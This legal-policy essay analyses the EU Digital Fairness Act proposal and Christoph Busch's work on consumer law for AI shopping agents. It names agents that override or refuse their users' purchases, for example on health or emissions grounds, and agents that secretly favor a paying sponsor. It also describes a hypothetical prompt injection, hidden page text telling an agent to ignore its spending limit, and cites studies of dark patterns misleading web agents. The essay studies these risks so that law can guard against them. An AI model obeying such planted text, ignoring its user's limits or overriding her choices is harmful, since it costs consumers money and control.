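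With the opt-out, the first headphone buyer could ask for the standard price. If that is 60 euros, she again saves 20, while the third buyer can still accept his personal price of 40. But if the shop set the standard price at 80 and called every lower price a personal discount, opting out would save her nothing. The SVRV doesn't propose a limit on the standard price, so the opt-out could be worth very little.

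### Should the EU take a break?

In late April 2026, the German economics ministry's commission on competition and AI asked for a moratorium on EU digital laws. It argued that companies need "regulatory breathing space", that existing law covers the practices in question, and that Germany should not support the Digital Fairness Act. It wanted the government to separate rules that promote competition, such as the DMA, from rules that serve other aims and burden companies disproportionately, such as the GDPR. It also proposed lighter rules for small and medium-sized firms than for large ones.

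This argument has some merit. The UCPD is broad enough that it could cover many of the disputed practices, as the SVRV itself conceded in 2025, and companies have had to adapt to several large digital laws within a few years. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry trade association, also argued that the problem was uneven enforcement and that duplicate rules would only burden companies that already comply.

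The council (SVRV) replied in early May with *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution*. Busch was one of six main authors. The paper rejects the division between competition rules and bureaucracy. It argues that consumer protection also promotes competition, because companies with better products win if the law stops companies from manipulating customers. The SVRV also points out that the DSA does not apply to ordinary online shops and many games.

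Its best argument is that an EU moratorium would not stop member states from passing their own laws. Italy, for instance, requires a reminder 30 days before some subscriptions renew, and Spain requires one at least 15 days before. A streaming company that sells across Europe has to check each country's law, and it would have more laws to check if the EU paused while member states kept legislating.

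The SVRV accepts the commission's proposal to lighten reporting and compliance duties for small firms, but not its proposal to weaken their customers' rights. If a buyer had fewer rights at a small shop than at Amazon, she would have a reason to choose Amazon, and the exemption would hurt the firms it was meant to help. The SVRV would prefer rules to be stricter where the risk to consumers is greater.

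The distinction is less clear in practice, because many of the rights that Busch wants take the form of design duties. A cancellation button gives customers a right, but the shop must pay to program it, which is a heavier burden for a small shop. Busch and colleagues suggest one solution when they discuss a right to speak to a human being in customer service. This right could apply only above a certain contract value, so that customers' rights would not depend on the size of the seller.

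### What the Commission proposed

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), keep most of its substance and add nearly twenty new duties, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), an analysis published the next day on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council still have to agree on it.

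Several features of the proposal match what the SVRV had asked for. The SVRV had preferred a regulation partly because the Commission could then enforce the rules itself, and the proposal would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU. Article 10 would ban manipulative design by every trader with an online interface, and the Commission would repeal a separate ban for financial services, as the SVRV had suggested. The Bundestag had asked for a general ban on dark patterns in December 2025, and the Commission had identified most of these problems in its own 2024 review, so, as with the model rules, the similarities do not prove that the SVRV influenced the proposal.

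Article 10 also takes much of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA, a provision the SVRV had criticized as unclear. Any added precision would have to come from a new list of forbidden designs, which the Commission could extend by delegated act.

The proposal contains the definition of influencers and the clear labels that the SVRV wanted. But it covers only influencers who are paid to promote products, while the SVRV had seen reasons to include those who are still building an audience and earn nothing yet.

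The proposal is much weaker on personalized prices. Article 13 would forbid them only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The headphone shop could still charge most adults 80, 60 and 40 euros, and Article 13 would not let them opt out. On advertising, Busch and colleagues had recommended a ban on exploiting any consumer's weaknesses, including temporary ones such as a low mood. The Commission's own impact assessment favored something similar, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on personalized advertising contains no such ban.

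The same analysis questions whether companies can redesign their interfaces within the proposed 12 months, and whether the Commission may add to a list of absolute bans without a new law. Before the proposal, industry had already objected more broadly that the EU should enforce the rules it has. *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA*, published in the Digital Fairness Act newsletter, reported that in spring 2026 one coalition was urging the Commission to focus on enforcement and simplification while another was demanding a more ambitious law.

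Digital-rights groups think Busch's approach, too, addresses the wrong problem. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of such groups, calls for a "structural fairness duty", arguing that the harm comes from business models built on profiling. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project in Amsterdam, argues that rules about individual decisions cannot deal with endless feeds and autoplay, which wear people down over time. It would widen the UCPD's definition of a commercial practice to cover all such influences.

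The Commission had considered a general duty to make products "fair by design", but Busch and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce something so vague. They would only have judges consider design choices when deciding whether a trader acted with professional diligence. For a checkout page, this is more convincing than a broad duty, because a judge can ask what a buyer would have done without the trick. The critics have the better argument on endless feeds, where there may be no single decision to examine. Busch and colleagues partly accept this, since they want a separate rule for addictive design instead of another amendment to the UCPD.

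## How should consumer law treat AI agents that buy for people?

In January 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Operator, an AI agent that could browse the web and buy things for its user. Busch took Operator as the starting point for *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025), an article in the *German Law Journal* that is central to his third main line of work. He uses the term "Custobot", from "customer" and "robot", for an agent that makes purchases for a consumer, such as ordering a taxi to the airport instead of only recommending one as a chatbot would.

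Busch argues that EU consumer law concentrates its protection on the "magical moment" when a buyer makes a contract. The seller must inform her and get her consent in the right form just before that moment, and she may change her mind just after it. When a Custobot makes the purchase, there may be no human present at that moment. The buyer made her real decision earlier, when she picked the agent and told it what she wanted and how much it could spend.

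### One vacuum cleaner, two programs

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a good vacuum cleaner for under 200 euros and charge it to her card. The agent compares forty models and orders one for 179 euros while she sleeps.

Consumers would benefit from knowing for certain that they have a contract when an AI agent buys for them. About 25 years ago, the E-Commerce Directive obliged member states to allow contracts by electronic means, and Busch wants EU law to require the same for contracts that AI agents conclude. The United Nations model law on automated contracting, adopted in July 2024, covers such contracts, but it is mainly for deals between businesses.

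The information the shop must disclose now goes to the agent. Busch proposed agentic disclosures for this situation, because a program can process a long list better than the consumer can. But the consumer will learn only what the agent passes on.

The payment button is a bigger problem. Some agents operate a website as a person would and can click the button, while others deal directly with the shop's software and never encounter one. In his July 2026 paper, Busch finds it unclear whether either kind of agent can "explicitly acknowledge" the obligation to pay on the consumer's behalf, or whether she must confirm the order herself. This uncertainty is riskiest for the shop, which could send out the vacuum cleaner and then find that the consumer owes nothing.

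If she doesn't like the machine, she can still withdraw within 14 days, but the shop's withdrawal button is useless to a program that doesn't use the web page. Busch suggests a "withdrawal API", a standard command that her agent could send to the shop's software. This would probably work better than the button, since the agent can keep track of the deadline for her.

Now suppose that the product page contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to ignore its spending limit, and the agent obeys and pays 450 euros for a different model. Computer scientists call this a prompt injection. According to Busch, EU consumer law offers little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader. He mentions several areas of law that lawyers could turn to but doesn't choose between them: the law on human agents who exceed their authority, and the rules on unauthorized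 payments, faulty digital content and defective products.

She could cancel this purchase under the right of withdrawal, though it would take some trouble and she might have to pay the return postage. She could not do so if the agent had bought a concert ticket, because EU law excludes events on a fixed date from that right. If the shop planted the text, few people would let it keep the money. The case is harder if a stranger hid the instruction in a customer review, because then neither the buyer nor the shop has done anything wrong. Only the provider could have made the agent more resistant, which is a good reason to make it pay at least part of the loss.

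### Is a Custobot an average consumer?

Busch considers whether Custobots might match the ideal of the average consumer, which behavioral researchers have long called unrealistic. An agent can cancel a trial subscription on time, and it may not be swayed by a low introductory rate.

He leaves the question open because the evidence on language models is mixed. In one study he cites, models showed human-like biases, such as risk aversion, in half of the experiments and seemed less biased in the other half. They may have picked up these biases from human writing or from the human feedback that developers use in training. Busch also points out that the same model may act cautiously or recklessly depending on its instructions, so courts may need a separate "average Custobot test". It is hard to see what courts would average, since a finding about one model with one set of instructions might not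 hold after the next update.

In 2025 Busch presumed that the color or size of a button would not fool an agent, and thought that product order on a page might influence agents less than people. Experiments from the same year give reason to doubt this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had several leading models shop in a mock marketplace where the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels were randomly varied. All the models favored the top row, though they differed in which column they favored.

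Dark patterns made for people also work on agents. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), Ersoy and colleagues built imitation shopping, streaming and news sites where they could turn dark patterns on and off. When a site contained one dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang gave agents 700 web tasks, 100 of them on real sites. The manipulative designs succeeded in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for human users.

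These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning made the agents more susceptible, so newer models alone may not solve the problem. By July 2026 Busch was more careful, calling agents' resistance to dark patterns a "plausible but unproven benefit".

Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. Researchers have made an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on it. Busch imagines a shop that alters some pixels in a product photo so that an agent misjudges what it shows, while a human visitor notices nothing. He expects honest sellers to start optimizing their pages for agents as they now do for search engines, and judges will have to decide when optimization becomes manipulation.

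### What the ELI Digital Assistants Rules would change

The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (the ELI Digital Assistants Rules), published in May 2025, answer some of these questions. Busch helped write them. Like the institute's platform rules, they are not binding.

The rules start from the consumer's right to use an agent. Under their "no barrier" principle, a shop could not prohibit agents in its terms or put technical obstacles in their way. The principle has exceptions. For example, a concert hall that sells at most four tickets per person may block agents that people use to get round the limit. Busch expects more such conflicts as agents spread, and leaves it to the courts to decide when a shop may block them.

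Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are already in court over this in the United States. Perplexity's tool Comet finds and buys products on Amazon for its users, and Amazon argues that this breaches its terms of use. Amazon won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court paused it in March 2026, according to *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows. The pause let Comet keep buying from Amazon while the case continued. Under the ELI rules, a term banning such tools would not bind the consumer. That alone might not protect Perplexity, because it is not a consumer, so the ban on technical obstacles could matter more to companies that make agents.

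To prevent manipulation, Article 23(a) bars a business from designing or running its online interface in a way that is likely to "materially distort or impair" a digital assistant's ability to perform its functions. The drafters modeled this on the dark-pattern ban in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which protects people's ability to make "free and informed decisions". They did not use that phrase for digital assistants. Busch thinks doing so would have been too bold, because it would imply that an agent has something like free will. The ELI version also covers any business, whereas Article 25 covers only online platforms.

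A shop that hid the instruction about the spending limit would clearly break this rule. But the rule is worded in terms of the agent's functions, which its provider largely determines. If a provider builds an agent to favor a paying partner's vacuum cleaners, the agent performs its functions perfectly when it picks one.

Article 12 therefore requires providers to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Someone using a search engine can see the alternatives in the results, but an agent may report only that it has bought something. Busch suggests that the law may also need a duty of "loyalty by design". He is right to want more than disclosure, because a buyer who knows that her agent earns commissions still can't tell whether a commission determined a particular purchase.

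An agent that knows a consumer's calendar, emails and past purchases could also manipulate her more effectively than a shop could. Some existing EU law would help. Busch thinks the rules on disclosing how rankings work probably apply to an agent's recommendations, because the rules are worded to cover any technology. It is less clear whether the Digital Services Act's rules on recommender systems apply, since an agent may not count as an online platform. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI, but in vague terms.

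Even an agent without a sponsor might not do as its user wishes. Busch discusses agents that suggest healthier food to someone who keeps ordering junk, and the more radical idea of an agent that refuses a purchase because of its greenhouse gas emissions. Such an agent might do some good, but it would restrict the choices of the person it is supposed to serve.

The rules combine design duties for agents with contract rights for consumers. This follows from Busch's point about the magical moment. If the human decision happens when the buyer sets up her agent, the law must ensure that she can set a spending limit then and that the agent will respect it. The contract rights cover cases where the design fails.

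### Writing the law into the software

AI agents and shops increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which set out the messages they exchange. In a July 2026 paper for the think tank CERRE, Busch proposes making information duties, consent and dispute resolution compulsory parts of such protocols, an approach he calls "compliance by protocol".

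In the vacuum cleaner case, the protocol might reject any order message that lacked the full price, the seller's name or the withdrawal terms. The shop could not leave them out, and no consumer association would have to check. But a protocol can only ensure that the seller enters a price, not that the price is correct. Companies write these protocols, so lawmakers would also need some control over private standards. Busch would postpone this step until it is clearer which standards will prevail.

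He also suggests "circuit-breakers". The law could require an agent to ask its user again before it buys anything above a certain value or in certain product categories. This might be unnecessary for a vacuum cleaner, but it would catch many expensive mistakes when the purchase is a used car. The threshold should be fairly high, because people who have to approve every small purchase will soon approve everything without looking.

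Busch thinks the rules should depend on how much the consumer still does. It may be enough to inform consumers when they confirm each purchase, but if the agent buys without confirmation, stricter rules should apply to its design.

He would also distinguish agents by where they operate. A marketplace's own agent may favor the marketplace's products. An independent agent that buys from many sites raises the question of who is liable for what. An agent built into a phone's operating system could become the main or even the only way to reach sellers. He warns that the same rules for all three would be too lenient for the operating system's agent or too strict for the independent agent, which is the more open and competitive model.

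Existing legal categories can be awkward to apply to AI agents, as in travel law. If an agent books a flight on one site and a hotel on another, this raises the question of whether the bookings form a "package" and, if so, who its "organiser" is. Busch thinks such special regimes need a separate review.

### Is it too early for rules?

In August 2025, Busch called for the Digital Fairness Act to cover AI agents explicitly. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025), a newsletter article on the reform, summarized his warning that the act might otherwise be outdated from the start. A year later, he argued that lawmakers who act too early may misjudge a technology that is still changing, but that if they act too late, harmful practices and powerful companies will already be established. He considers acting too late the greater risk now, and points to online platforms,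 which the EU regulated only when doing so had become difficult and costly.

He also writes that if the EU did nothing, cautious providers might keep their agents out of Europe, while others might launch them anyway and leave their customers with less protection than people who shop for themselves.

His figures for the market are weaker evidence. The bank Morgan Stanley forecasts that agents could handle 10 to 20 percent of online purchases by 2030, and the consultancy McKinsey expects them to steer 3 to 5 trillion dollars of sales worldwide by then. He also cites McKinsey for the statement that 46 percent of EU consumers use AI to discover products, but that figure doesn't measure how many would let an agent pay. The paper's corporate supporters, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, have a commercial interest in how the law treats agents.

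One argument for waiting is that existing law already applies. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority made clear that consumer law covers what AI agents do just as it covers other conduct (Black, *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers*). The German industry association Bitkom (2026) makes the familiar call for better enforcement instead of new rules.

The British position is sensible, but its guidance is for businesses that use agents. Under it, a shop can't blame its software for misleading a customer. The guidance doesn't settle whether a customer's agent can press the payment button for her. Enforcement won't settle that either, because the authorities would first have to know what the rule is.

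Busch therefore makes a convincing case for acting now on the gaps he calls most urgent, which are the validity of agents' contracts, the acknowledgement of payment and the protection of agents from manipulation. The solutions to these don't depend on which company or protocol becomes dominant. The argument for waiting is stronger for detailed technical rules, and Busch largely accepts it. He wants the Commission to begin with a few targeted legal changes and guidance on how current law applies to agents.

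### Agents in the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's proposal of November 2026 covers agents in Articles 26 and 27, which apply to "automated systems", meaning software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. The fullest account of these articles is *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, by the Czech technology journalist Dolejš. The law firm Bristows thinks the definition could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

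A company that offers consumers such a system would have to give them clear controls. On first use, each consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- She confirms every contract that the agent proposes.
- She confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- She confirms nothing, and the agent buys on its own.

She could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asked for her consent, it would first have to tell her the basic facts, including the price and who the seller is.

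This matches Busch's view that protection should start when the consumer sets up the agent. According to Dolejš, the Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's work on agents, which is better evidence of his influence than similar wording would be. Busch called the two articles the most innovative part of the proposal and said that a duty to inform consumers should stop agents from becoming "double agents". In expert comments written with colleagues, he welcomed the rules because they should leave consumers in control of automated purchases.

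The proposal differs from Busch's ideas in some respects. His circuit-breaker would have made the agent ask again before certain purchases, whatever the user preferred, while the proposal's third setting lets users turn off confirmation altogether. They would make this choice at first use, before knowing how well the agent shops. The broad definition also puts a simple reordering tool in the same category as an agent in a phone's operating system, although Busch wanted to distinguish between types of agents.

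In the comment *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, criticizes the proposal as a whole for leaving too much of the work to users. The three settings are open to that criticism because how well they protect people depends on what those people choose. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) declined to judge yet whether the proposal protects consumers well when AI agents are involved.

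The payment button rule is in a different law, the Consumer Rights Directive. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that a separate directive will amend the Consumer Rights Directive, mainly to reduce the administrative burden on traders. Parliament and the Council could use the amending directive to settle whether an agent may acknowledge an obligation to pay on a consumer's behalf.

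Article 10 of the proposal covers manipulation more narrowly than the ELI's Article 23(a). As quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it forbids interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers", or otherwise to distort their economic behavior. The woman with the vacuum cleaner never saw the page with the hidden instruction, so it did not deceive her. Her lawyer could argue that the shop distorted her economic behavior through her agent, and a court might well agree, but she would not need that argument under the ELI wording.
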